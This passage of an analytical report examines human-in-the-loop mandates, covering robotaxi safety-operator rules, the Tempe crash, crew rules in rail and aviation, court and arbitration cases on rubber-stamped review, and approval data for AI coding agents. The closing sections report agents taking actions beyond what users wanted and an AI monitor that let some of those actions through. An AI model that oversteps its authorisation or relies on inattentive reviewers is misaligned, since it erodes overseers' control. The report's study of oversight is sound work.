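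People have long argued over whether an operator rule amounts to a ban. When California was considering a similar bill for trucks, the Teamsters (2024) said the bill was "not a ban on self-driving technology" and accused the industry of wanting a ban on humans in trucks. The union was right that a company can operate under such a rule. Tesla, for example, started its robotaxi service in Austin in 2025 with an employee in each car's passenger seat. But paying a monitor on every trip, which took 40 percent of the fare in the earlier taxi example, removes most of the reason to invest in the technology.

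The Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.3669*, which the Teamsters support, covers freight as well as passengers. A human safety operator would have to be physically present and able to monitor the vehicle and intervene, "including but not limited to operating or shutting off the vehicle". This wording might allow a person in the passenger seat with a stop button, whereas the Minneapolis monitor needed the steering and pedals within reach. The requirement would apply only while a vehicle is carrying people or goods. An empty robotaxi on its way to a customer could hit a pedestrian just as easily as an occupied one, but it would apparently need nobody aboard.

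Boston city councilors also proposed a rule in 2025, so Rogelberg is wrong to say that Minneapolis was alone. The ordinance would keep self-driving cars off the streets until the city had studied their effect on drivers' jobs (Claims Journal, 2025). An advisory committee with seats for the Teamsters and three other labor organizations would then recommend whether to allow the cars at all (Reason, 2025). Any permit would have to require a safety operator. In a post quoted in The Daily Upside's *Boston wages war on Waymo*, Waymo's spokesperson said that Boston would be banning the cars "based entirely on vibes".

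GBH's *Driverless cars run into resistance at Boston City Council* (2025) quotes a city administration official, Jascha Franklin-Hodge, who said Waymo had not yet shown that it could operate in a place like Boston. The council postponed its vote, and in October 2025 the chair of the committee reviewing the ordinance said it needed more work.

### Whether the proposals kept vehicles out

None of these operator rules took effect, so their record shows only what the prospect of a rule does.

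| Place | Proposal or rule | Latest status | Driverless service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minneapolis | Monitor in every robotaxi | Override of veto failed, October 2026 | None; Waymo tests with drivers |
| Massachusetts | Operator aboard with passengers or freight | Senate version in committee, March 2026 | State dropped a plan to legalize it |
| Boston | Impact study, then an operator in every car | Vote postponed, 2025 | Depends on state and city permission |
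| Washington, D.C. | Legalization with labor protections | Committee rejected it, November 2026 | Not legalized |
| Portland, Oregon | Fleet caps and other limits | Under discussion, July 2026 | None; Waymo maps with a safety driver |
| California (large trucks) | Prohibition | Ended April 2026; union suing | New rules open the way |

Massachusetts is the clearest case of labor keeping driverless cars out, and unions did it without passing their operator bill. In spring 2026, Governor Maura Healey's administration considered legalizing driverless ride-hailing through an economic development bill. Labor leaders rejected the idea at meetings in April and May because they feared it would eliminate union jobs and spread to trucking and public transportation, according to *Maura Healey drops driverless-car plan after labor pushback* (Bennett, 2026). The administration left the provision out, and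 neither chamber added it. *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026) gives much of the credit to the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 gig workers. The operator bill was still with the Joint Committee on Transportation in March, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to the safety of autonomous vehicles*.

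Unions could do this because Massachusetts had not yet authorized the service. Where robotaxis are already legal, opponents have to pass a new measure, and in Minneapolis they fell two votes short. Existing law seems to have mattered more than the strength of the case for a human monitor.

The evidence that operator proposals delay vehicles is weaker. Waymo began testing in the Twin Cities in November 2025 and continued throughout the dispute, so the prospect of a rule did not drive it away. It might have launched sooner in a friendlier city, but it had not announced a launch date in Portland either. *Portland moves to regulate robotaxis* (Pickar, 2026) describes a debate there over fleet caps and service areas. Mapping and testing a new city takes time, and snow is a further obstacle in Boston and Minneapolis.

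Waymo's fleet grew almost sixfold during these disputes. Local resistance may have slowed that growth somewhat, but it seems mainly to have affected where the cars operated.

California's ban on self-driving trucks also suggests that restrictions move automation elsewhere. *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that until April 2026 California was the only state to prohibit large self-driving vehicles, partly because unions objected to the loss of jobs. Developers took their trucks to other states, and in 2025 the self-driving truck company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the cab. An operator rule would probably have had no greater effect, because it is less strict than a ban.

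Within weeks Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat because the truck's manufacturer, Paccar, asked for one. Aurora said it did not need the observer for safety. The observers stayed in its Paccar trucks for the rest of 2025, so a supplier imposed much the same requirement that Governor Newsom had vetoed in California.

The Teamsters sued California in August 2026, calling the new truck rules "an existential threat" to hundreds of thousands of union jobs. A union win could keep driverless trucks off California's roads for longer, but it would have much less effect on the technology, because deployment is expanding quickly in other states (Chenoweth, 2026, *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*).

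### The safety operator in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself with a safety operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash in a 2019 report.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it never correctly predicted that she would cross the car's path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, to avoid reacting to false alarms. It sounded an alert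 0.2 seconds before impact.

The operator was looking down at her phone until about a second before the car hit Herzberg. At roughly 45 miles an hour, the car covered about 370 feet in the 5.6 seconds after it detected Herzberg. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes firmly needs around 200 feet to stop. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen its force.

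The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, ineffective operator supervision and a lack of measures against complacency. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one a few months earlier. It seldom checked the recordings from the camera pointed at the operator, and it had disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, that braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

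The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. This outcome fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, although the operator's conduct was part of the cause.

Uber's operator would have met the Minneapolis requirements, since she had a paid job, a license and immediate access to the controls. Neither the Minneapolis conditions nor the Massachusetts bill mentions attention, rest breaks or checks on the human monitor. A rule requiring these would be more likely to prevent a crash like the one in Tempe.

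The Tempe crash shows that an employer can comply with an operator rule and get almost no oversight from it. But a single crash can't establish how many dangerous errors safety operators catch, because when they take over in time, there is usually no accident to investigate.

### Robotaxi injuries and the cost of delay

A monitor can also prevent only the crashes the car would otherwise have had, and these appear to be rare. Rogelberg reports that a July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's vehicles were involved in crashes at a lower rate than cars driven by people.

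Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) examined 56.7 million miles that the company's cars drove without a human driver, up to January 2025. They compared the crashes Waymo had to report to the federal government with a benchmark for human drivers in the same cities. They built the benchmark from police crash reports and traffic data, adjusting for unreported crashes and for the parts of each city where Waymo drives. Waymo's rate of crashes with a suspected serious injury was 85 percent lower than the human benchmark, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 39 to 99 percent.

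The interval is wide because serious crashes are uncommon. The result depends on how the benchmark was adjusted, and Waymo was not yet carrying the public on freeways. Still, even the low end of the interval is a large reduction.

This is the basis of the objection that operator rules could lead to more deaths. Suppose human drivers have three injury crashes per million miles and robotaxis have 80 percent fewer, or 0.6. In a city where robotaxis would replace 10 million miles of human driving a year, they would reduce injury crashes on those miles from 30 to 6. If monitors prevented a third of those 6, 4 would remain.

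The rule would prevent two injury crashes a year if the company ran the same service with monitors, but would cause 24 more if the company stayed away. Each 1 percent of miles that returned to human drivers would add 0.26 crashes, so the rule would do more harm than good once that share exceeded about 8 percent. A company that had to pay a monitor on every trip would almost certainly cut its service by more than that.

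These numbers are illustrative, and they favor the robotaxis because some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or walked, so their trips would not replace miles driven by people. A monitor would also be more useful in a city with unfamiliar weather or streets, which is a good reason to require one at first. Waymo already tests its cars in new cities with people behind the wheel. The practical disagreement is about who decides when the monitor can leave, and on what evidence. Supporters of the Minneapolis ordinance described it as a way to protect drivers' jobs, and a safer car would not address that concern.

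### Failures that the averages miss

Unions reply that averages can hide unusual situations. Steve South of Teamsters Local 25 told a Massachusetts rally that driverless cars lack the common sense to make split-second decisions and that "this isn't just about jobs", according to the Worcester Business Journal.

The rarest and worst outcomes are hard to measure. The United States has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so average human drivers would cause about 0.7 deaths in 56.7 million miles. Zero or one robotaxi death over that distance would be weak evidence of whether robotaxis are safer. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it was no more deadly than human drivers.

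An attentive monitor might catch some unusual errors. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had failed to stop properly for school buses, an error any licensed driver would recognize. MPR News lists among critics' safety concerns another Waymo recall, covering its entire US fleet, over a glitch that could send cars through freeway work zones at speed.

A monitor would find it very hard to stay attentive, however. If she rode 25,000 miles a year, at the example's rate of 0.6 injury crashes per million miles, she could expect one injury crash every 67 years. She would see near misses more often, but automation bias is strongest when a machine is nearly always right, and she would get very little practice at noticing errors.

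A monitor would be much more useful after a car has stopped in the wrong place. In 2023, San Francisco's fire chief complained of more than 50 incidents in which driverless cars had interfered with her crews. A person in the car would not need unusual vigilance to notice a firefighter at the window, and could move the car if it had a steering wheel.

The Teamsters (2024) made this point about blocked streets and first responders in support of a New York bill on heavy vehicles. They also cited the case of a woman seriously injured in San Francisco in October 2023. A human-driven car hit her first and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. A monitor who had seen her fall would have had good reason to keep the robotaxi from moving again, but very little time to do it.

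Companies already keep humans in the loop remotely. When a Waymo car's software has low confidence about what to do, the car can send a request to remote workers, who answer without driving it. One worker can serve many cars, so this costs far less than putting someone in each car.

Remote help works badly when many cars need it at once. During a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo vehicles blocked streets where traffic lights were out, and the company temporarily suspended service. Waymo said its cars normally treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. The outage caused a surge of requests and a backlog.

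If 1,000 driverless cars each need one minute of remote help every two hours, they generate 500 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep about eight people busy. A company might employ 12 to be safe. If a blackout means each car needs help every 10 minutes, the work rises to 6,000 minutes an hour and requires 100 people. With only 12, many cars would have to wait for help, which they would not if each had a human monitor aboard.

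Regulators could require more remote staff instead. A bill in Washington, D.C., would have let the city set a ratio of remote operators to vehicles, limit the operators' hours and require them to hold driver's licenses (Rogers, 2026, *DC Bill Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*). The ratio and the limit on hours address overload and fatigue, which the proposals for in-car monitors mostly ignore. The bill would also have capped each fleet at 200 vehicles and given rideshare drivers the right to organize. A council committee killed it on November 12 (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*).

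### Train crews and airline pilots

Unions and regulators have defended two other operator rules mainly on safety grounds. Both concern whether a second person should stay aboard.

In 2016, the Federal Railroad Administration proposed requiring at least two crew members on most American trains. One reason was the 2013 disaster at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, where an unattended oil train rolled downhill and killed 47 people. An engineer working alone had parked it without setting enough handbrakes. Canada's Transportation Safety Board could not conclude that a second crew member would have prevented the accident.

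The agency withdrew its proposal in 2019, under the first Trump administration, because it had no reliable data showing that one-person crews were less safe. In 2024, under President Biden, it adopted a similar rule, still without decisive accident statistics. It relied on what second crew members do, such as checking the engineer's actions, dealing with blocked crossings and helping in an emergency. A railroad that wants to run a train with a one-person crew generally has to assess the risks and, in many cases, seek approval. The rule took effect in June 2024, and railroads sued to overturn it.

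A second crew member does not always prevent an accident. In 2012 two freight trains collided near Goodwell, Oklahoma, killing three crew members, although each train had both an engineer and a conductor. The NTSB found that one engineer's eyesight was too poor to read the signals and that his conductor had disengaged from his duties. The NTSB also cited the lack of positive train control, which automatically stops a train if its crew fails to obey a signal. That automatic safeguard might have worked despite the crew's failure, as Volvo's emergency brake might have in Tempe.

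In Europe, aircraft manufacturers wanted permission for long flights on which one pilot would control the plane during cruise while the other rested. Both would be at the controls for takeoff and landing. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency commissioned a study, published in 2025, which found that, with current cockpits, this could not be shown to be as safe as having two pilots on duty. The risks included sudden illness, drowsiness, grogginess after waking, and the loss of a colleague to catch mistakes. The agency shelved its plans to allow such flights and kept the two-pilot requirement.

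Aviation medicine has a rough estimate of how much a second pilot reduces the risk of a crash. A pilot with a 1 percent chance of becoming incapacitated in a given year has about a one-in-a-million chance in any given hour. Only about a tenth of flying time is critical enough for incapacitation to cause a crash immediately. If the other pilot fails to take over in one case out of 100, the risk is 1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100, or one crash per billion flight hours. With nobody to take over, incapacitation would lead to a crash at any stage of the flight, so the risk would be one crash per million hours, or 1,000 times higher.

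This calculation assumes that the two pilots fail independently, so whatever disables one leaves the other able to act. The second pilot also works throughout the flight, which keeps her skills fresh and her attention on the aircraft. A robotaxi monitor has neither advantage if the job is only to watch a car drive itself.

The rail and aviation regulators both had little evidence from one-person operations, partly because their rules had kept such operations rare, so the outcome depended on who had the burden of proof. The railroad agency dropped its rule when it thought it had to show that one-person crews were dangerous. In Europe, manufacturers had to show that one pilot was as safe as two, so the two-pilot rule stayed. Some cities have let robotaxis run without an operator aboard, which has provided the kind of injury data that the rail and aviation regulators lacked.

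### What transfers to AI agents

A rule that requires one person per vehicle is expensive but possible, since a city has a limited number of cars and each moves at a speed people can follow. AI agents aren't limited in number or speed in this way. People in Yan's experiment took about eight seconds to decide on each action, so an agent that took one action per second would need eight people to approve everything it did. A company running 10,000 copies of that agent would need 80,000 people.

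Human help after a failure transfers better to AI agents. A stopped robotaxi can stay where it is until someone moves it, and an agent can often pause until a person has looked at the problem. But an agent that halts halfway through moving a hospital's patient records may cause as much trouble as a car that halts in front of a fire truck. A useful mandate would require developers to give agents safe stopping points and to employ enough people to respond when thousands of agents need help at once.

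Identical software makes the same mistake in every car, so Waymo has to change the whole fleet, and disciplining one monitor or repairing one vehicle won't fix the problem. Its recalls suggest that rules for AI agents should also require someone to have the authority and the technical means to suspend every copy once a serious fault appears in one.

Some developers use a second AI system to check the first because it can keep up with the first system's speed. As in the pilots' calculation, the benefit depends on the two failing at different times and for different reasons. A second copy of the same model may have the same blind spots.

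## Disputes and records that show how human review works

Companies that let software make decisions about people often say that a human checks the results. In a few cases, a court, regulator, arbitrator or reporter later examined what the human had done, and usually found that the human had done very little.

### Amazon's supervisors and Cigna's doctors

After Amazon fired a worker at its Baltimore warehouse, the worker complained to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces private-sector labor law. In a 2018 letter defending the dismissal, a lawyer for Amazon explained how the company managed productivity at the warehouse. *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'* (Lecher, 2019) reported that Amazon had fired "hundreds" of people there between August 2017 and September 2018 for missing their quotas. Amazon's system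 tracked each worker's rate and generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". It also sent an alert when someone stopped scanning packages, according to Technical.ly.

No law required Amazon to have a person review these dismissals. But after the letter became public, the company said supervisors could override the system. Amazon told KUOW, a Seattle radio station, that it was "absolutely not true that employees are terminated through an automatic system".

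Both accounts could be true if supervisors had the power to intervene but seldom used it. Each account also suited its purpose. The first helped Amazon answer the complaint, because it is harder to argue that a worker was fired for annoying a supervisor if supervisors had no part in the firing. The second suited the public, who are more comfortable with firings that a person has decided. Amazon didn't publish a count of overrides, which would have shown how much the supervisors mattered. The dispute led to no finding on the supervisors' role and no remedy.

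Many states expect a doctor to examine a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that software at the insurer Cigna compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and treatments the company would cover for it. When a claim didn't match the list, the software passed it to a doctor to sign the denial. According to Cigna's records, its doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

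At that speed, all 300,000 denials would have taken about 100 hours, compared with 5,000 hours at one minute each. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took 10 seconds to submit 50 denials at a time.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the process applied to simple, low-cost claims and took place after treatment, so it didn't stop anyone from getting care. If the software was only matching codes, a doctor might be able to confirm its answer in a second, but the signature would then add no medical judgment, which was the reason for requiring a doctor. Patients sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of their case to proceed.

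### Uber's fraud team

The most detailed examination of human reviewers took place in Amsterdam, after Uber closed the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud. The drivers argued that Uber had violated Article 22 of the GDPR, the European rule on decisions based solely on automated processing.

Uber replied that people had made the decisions. Its software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and a risk team in Kraków, Poland, then investigated. Two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account, and its protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's data. As written, this process was stricter than the review SB 947 requires.

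The Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's description and ruled that humans had intervened meaningfully, according to the law firm De Clercq. On April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that ruling for three of the four drivers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the outcome, and that the judges saw no evidence that it had contacted the three drivers or let them respond. The judges also had no examples or figures of the Kraków team speaking to a suspended driver before deciding whether to close the account, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. They concluded that Uber had not shown that its reviews were "much more than a purely symbolic act".

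The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed the driver before closing the account. An interview is fairly good evidence of real review, since it can bring out facts the software doesn't have, and someone can later confirm that the interview took place. It isn't proof, because a company could hold a short scripted call and ignore the answers.

The two courts reached different results mainly because they asked for different evidence. The lower court relied on Uber's account of its procedure, while the appeal judges wanted signs that the procedure had affected these drivers. SB 947 puts a similar burden of proof on employers, but an employer could meet it with a record showing only that someone had looked at the system's data again.

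The drivers won information about the decisions, and the judges rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets justified withholding it. Uber did not fully comply. In October 2023, the District Court ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, published by the ADCU, a British union of app-based drivers. The union had brought the case with Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps workers obtain their data. Without that support, two drivers in Britain and Portugal would have had to return to a Dutch court on their own to enforce the order.

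In a linked case, the Court of Appeal ordered Ola Cabs, another ride-hailing company, to explain how it used "fraud probability scores" and earnings profiles to allocate work and fares, TaxiPoint reported. An earlier ruling had classified Ola's deductions from drivers' pay as automated decisions, which gave drivers more rights to challenge them, according to ADCU.

A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's systems had suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to raise fares. They had also suspended drivers with low customer ratings, some permanently. *Automated decisions*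 (2026), from the French data protection authority CNIL, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

Uber has appealed. It says it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It also says it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, as Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The Dutch authority based the fine on Uber's worldwide revenue, so the amount doesn't depend on how many drivers lost work. Under SB 947, by contrast, the civil penalties for 126 unreviewed dismissals would come to $63,000, which Uber could treat as a minor expense.

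The fine came six years after the drivers' first complaint in 2020. By then Uber had stopped the practices, but drivers who want compensation still have to seek it separately. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action.

### Foodinho and the right to reach a human

In October 2022, a 26-year-old courier died in a road accident in Florence while making a delivery for Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo. Foodinho's system then sent him a standard message saying that it had deactivated his account. According to QuotidianoPiù (2024), the company explained that the message had gone out automatically because it had no procedure for such serious cases. Anyone who had read the case before the message went out would almost certainly have stopped it, without needing special skill or vigilance.

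Italy's data protection authority opened an investigation into Foodinho on its own initiative. It carried out inspections in December 2022, in February and March 2023, and again that July after someone reported how the company's courier app handled data (Garante Privacy, 2024). The authority found that Foodinho had unlawfully processed the data of more than 35,000 couriers and had not guaranteed them human intervention in automated decisions. It fined the company €5 million.

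This was Foodinho's second fine. In 2021, Garante Privacy had fined it €2.6 million, partly over Jarvis, the software that assigned orders, and the "excellence system" that rated its couriers. The authority accepted that Foodinho could use Article 22's exception for contracts, but found that it had not given couriers a suitable way to obtain human intervention or contest decisions.

A formal right to human intervention, and a fine for ignoring it, had therefore not been enough. In 2024 the authority gave more detailed orders, requiring Foodinho to revise its deactivation messages and provide tools for couriers to obtain human intervention, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. But the person a courier reaches can still uphold the algorithm's decision without examining it, so someone would have to inspect that person's work to know whether the orders succeeded.

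### The Politico arbitration

In these European cases, workers relied on a general privacy law. Journalists at Politico had negotiated their own rule, and their dispute is the clearest test so far of a human-in-the-loop mandate won by a union.

The PEN Guild represents journalists at Politico and its sister publication, E&E News. Its first contract, which members ratified in 2024, requires 60 days' notice and good-faith bargaining before the company introduces AI tools that materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI used in newsgathering must meet Politico's ethical standards and include human oversight, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025).

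Politico launched two AI products without giving that notice. The first, Live Summaries, produced running accounts of the 2024 Democratic National Convention and the vice-presidential debate, which Politico published prominently on its homepage. The summaries bypassed the newsroom's normal content system, so no human edited them, and Politico didn't correct their factual errors.

The second, Capitol AI Report-Builder, produced 500-word policy reports for subscribers, with headlines and citations to Politico journalists' work. No editor reviewed these either. Techdirt's *Politico's Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI* reported that the arbitrator found "glaring errors" in them and called some of the material "erroneous and even absurd". Boston DSA's *AI in Court*, a sympathetic account of the union's case, cites examples including a failure to recognize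 that the Supreme Court had overturned *Roe v. Wade*.

Politico argued that the contract didn't cover these tools because its technology and business staff had developed them. If the arbitrator had accepted this argument, an employer could have avoided almost any AI clause by giving the project to another department. Readers would still have seen the output under Politico's name, and the report builder drew on the journalists' articles.

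The arbitrator ruled for the union on November 26, 2025, finding that Politico had violated its duties on notice, bargaining and human oversight. He wrote that AI was "the clear winner" if speed was the goal, but that AI "as used in these instances" could not yet match humans on accuracy and accountability. The finding is narrow because he was judging two unedited products, not whether AI could ever help write reliable news.

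The parties then negotiated a remedy, and after several months Politico agreed to shut down the report builder and not to revive Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. The mandate therefore restrained these two uses of AI more than a review rule alone would have. Such a rule would have let both products continue with an editor added, but the union also had a claim over their introduction and could bargain over whether they should exist.

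The mandate was much less effective at preventing errors. The union filed its first grievance in August 2024, and Politico used Live Summaries again for the debate on October 1. The ruling came 14 months later, and the report builder closed even later. During that time, the mandate did not stop mistaken reports from reaching subscribers.

The Politico case was also easy to decide on human review, because no human reviewed the summaries. The arbitrator's decision would have been harder if an editor had glanced at each summary for five seconds before clicking "publish." The clause requires human oversight but doesn't specify how careful it must be, so Politico's lawyers could reasonably have argued that a quick look was enough.

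### What unions add to a legal requirement

The oversight requirement at Politico had an effect because the union could file a grievance and take it to an arbitrator. Workers covered only by SB 947 depend on a public official to act. A union can pursue a case that is too small for a regulator, but it too must decide which grievances are worth the cost.

The McClatchy newspaper chain allows a rough comparison between newsrooms with and without a union. McClatchy uses an AI tool powered by Anthropic's Claude to repackage reporters' stories for different audiences. At the Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania, which has no union, these articles carry the reporter's name and a note about AI. Columbia Journalism Review's *Fighting the Machine* (2026) describes how reporters at the Sacramento Bee, whose contract includes AI provisions, withhold their names. Several of McClatchy's unions have filed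 grievances alleging that the company introduced the tool without the advance notice their contracts require.

The difference concerns who appears to endorse the articles, and it isn't evidence that editors at the Bee catch more of the tool's mistakes. Refusing can also put reporters at a disadvantage, even where a contract allows it. Reporters at the Idaho Statesman, another McClatchy paper, fear that if they keep their names off AI-generated stories, they will fall behind in the page views that managers track.

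A contract clause is also more durable than a company policy. The New York Times already prohibits newsroom use of generative AI without human guidance and review, but its managers resisted putting that rule in the union contract, arguing that they needed flexibility as the technology changed. A ProPublica executive made a similar point about multiyear contracts, saying it was too early to know how the tools would develop. This objection is reasonable for a long list of permitted and forbidden uses, but weaker for a clause like Politico's, which requires the company to negotiate over each significant new tool as it arrives.

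Unions can also negotiate protection against unfair dismissal, which may help workers more than any rule about software. Most American employers can fire someone without a good reason, so an employer whose automated score fails SB 947's check can often dismiss the worker anyway. Many union contracts require "just cause" for dismissal, which the employer must prove to an arbitrator. In August 2026, an arbitrator ordered the Washington Post to reinstate the columnist Karen Attiah with back pay because the newspaper had not shown good and sufficient cause to fire her, Fortune (2026) reported. AI played no part in her dismissal, but an arbitrator could apply the same test to one based on a productivity score, and could order reinstatement rather than the information that the Uber drivers won in 2023.

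Access to records is another advantage. American employers must generally give a union the information it needs to pursue a grievance, which might include a system's error rate or a reviewer's log. On August 4, 2025, the Washington-Baltimore News Guild accused Politico of refusing to provide information, but the NLRB (2025) approved the withdrawal of the charge the next day, so the dispute didn't test how far this duty extends to AI.

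Protecting reviewers from retaliation is hard because they may not be in the union. Federal labor law excludes supervisors from the right to unionize, and the people who check dismissals are often supervisors or personnel managers. A union contract can protect a nurse who rejects a treatment recommendation or a journalist who refuses to publish a summary, but it would usually do much less for a warehouse manager who refuses to confirm that a packer deserves to be fired. Such managers would need protection by statute, as in the EU's Platform Work Directive.

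No study appears to show that any of these union powers makes reviewers override software more often. The cases show that unions can punish a missing review, obtain records and sometimes get rid of a tool. A nurse with a strong contract plausibly rejects more bad recommendations than one who fears for her job, but she may also reject more good ones. A useful study would compare how many planted errors nurses catch at hospitals that use the same software, some with such contracts and some without.

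### How often people approve what agents ask to do

AI developers have far more data on approvals than courts do, because their products record every response to a permission request. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93 percent of these requests.

This figure alone can't show whether the users were careful. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 20 of which would cause harm, and its user approves 930. The 70 refusals might include all 20 harmful requests or none of them, so the oversight value could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. One would expect a high approval rate both from a careful user of a good agent and from someone who approves almost everything without reading it.

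In a study of how people use its agents, published in February 2026, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run with automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. In these sessions, the agent acts without waiting for permission, so the user is on the loop rather than in it.

If harmful actions were spread evenly across sessions, this change would reduce the share that users could refuse in advance from 80 to 60 percent. Permission requests would then stop a quarter fewer harmful actions, even if users reviewed the remaining requests just as carefully.

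Experienced users partly make up for this by stepping in while the agent works. Anthropic found that they interrupted Claude Code in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for newer users. They may have learned that watching for trouble is a better use of attention than approving every small step. However, many interruptions probably concern the direction of the work rather than safety, and an interruption may come too late if the agent has already deleted a file.

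The data also can't separate the effect of experience from differences between people, because users who dislike an agent may give up after 10 sessions, leaving those who trust it more. The finding is consistent with Yu and colleagues' study of code review, in which reviewers approved more as they gained experience, but neither result shows that approvals became less accurate.

Long experience in a field doesn't always make someone a good overseer. Mitchell and colleagues note that experts rely too heavily on AI in areas just outside their expertise, for example when a skilled developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. An employer could truthfully call that developer an experienced reviewer, and a rule requiring "relevant expertise" might not exclude them.

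Anthropic responded to the high approval rate by offering a mode in which an AI model decides which actions to block. In the company's own tests, the full system let through 17 percent of a small set of real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted. In Yan's experiment, people who answered every request approved 40 percent of the excessive actions. The tests used different actions, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest an automated check might catch more than a tired human. An employer required to keep a human in the loop couldn't replace the reviewer with such a check, but it could use one to help the reviewer decide where to look.

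### Records that would expose rubber-stamping

The disputes show several ways human review can fail. At Politico no reviewer existed, Foodinho's couriers couldn't reach one, and Uber couldn't show that its reviewers had influenced the decisions. These examples are weak evidence of how often review fails elsewhere. A worker whose reviewer catches a mistake keeps her job and has no reason to sue, so successful reviews rarely lead to a court case. Companies that keep poor records may also avoid scrutiny.

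Cigna's figures come closer to measuring how common a failure was, because they cover every denial that went through one process over two months. But they measure only how quickly the doctors worked, not how many of the 300,000 patients should have been paid. Estimating that would require carefully examining a random sample of the denials.

Employers could keep several records that would help an inspector or a union identify rubber-stamping.

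| Record | Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation | Where it mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Seconds for a decision that requires reading | The case really was simple | Cigna |
| Override rate | Almost no overrides, although audits find errors | The audited cases were unusual | Amazon, which published no figure |
| Contact with the person affected | No interviews or requests for a response | Documents settled the matter | Uber |
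| Edit history | Output goes out unchanged | The draft was good | Politico |
| Outcome of appeals | Most appeals succeed | New evidence arrived after the first decision | Health insurance |

None of these records is reliable alone. An employer could easily inflate its average time per case by keeping each file open on screen for five minutes. If the employer rewarded overrides, reviewers might reject some sound decisions to look independent.

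The override rate is most useful alongside an independent estimate of how often the software is wrong. Suppose a reviewer has approved 200 dismissals in a row. If 5 percent of the software's proposals are mistaken, the chance that all 200 were sound is about 1 in 28,000, so the reviewer has almost certainly missed something. If only 0.2 percent are mistaken, there is a 67 percent chance that all 200 were sound, and the record is no cause for suspicion. To estimate the error rate, the auditor has to check a random sample of cases without relying on the reviewer's verdicts.

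Appeals can reveal mistakes that the first reviewer missed, but most people don't appeal. In Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that many older Americans use, patients or their doctors appealed about 12 percent of denied requests for prior approval in 2023, according to the health policy organization KFF. Insurers partly or fully reversed about 82 percent of the appealed denials, or nearly 10 percent of all denials (0.12 × 0.82). The true share of mistakes could be much higher if the people who didn't appeal had equally good cases, or only a little higher if they knew their cases were weak.

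Some reversals happen because a doctor sends in a missing document, so they don't prove that the first reviewer was careless. Recording the reason for each reversal would help. If the decisive fact was already in the file, the first reviewer probably overlooked it or never opened the file.

Unions are in a good position to demand such records, but employers could also use a log of every case and pause to discipline workers, especially where the reviewers are nurses or other union members. A contract could let the union see figures for each department while limiting managers' access to individual logs. An inspector could then see that a department was approving claims in 1.2 seconds each, and ask why its managers had assigned so many.

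## How far the mandates reach into AI companies' own work

AI developers keep logs of what their agents do, but none of the labor mandates gives unions or inspectors access to those logs. Outsiders learn how companies build the strongest models mostly from what the companies publish and from the few evaluators the companies let in. Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures, which show AI doing a large share of the work of building AI.

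### AI's share of the work

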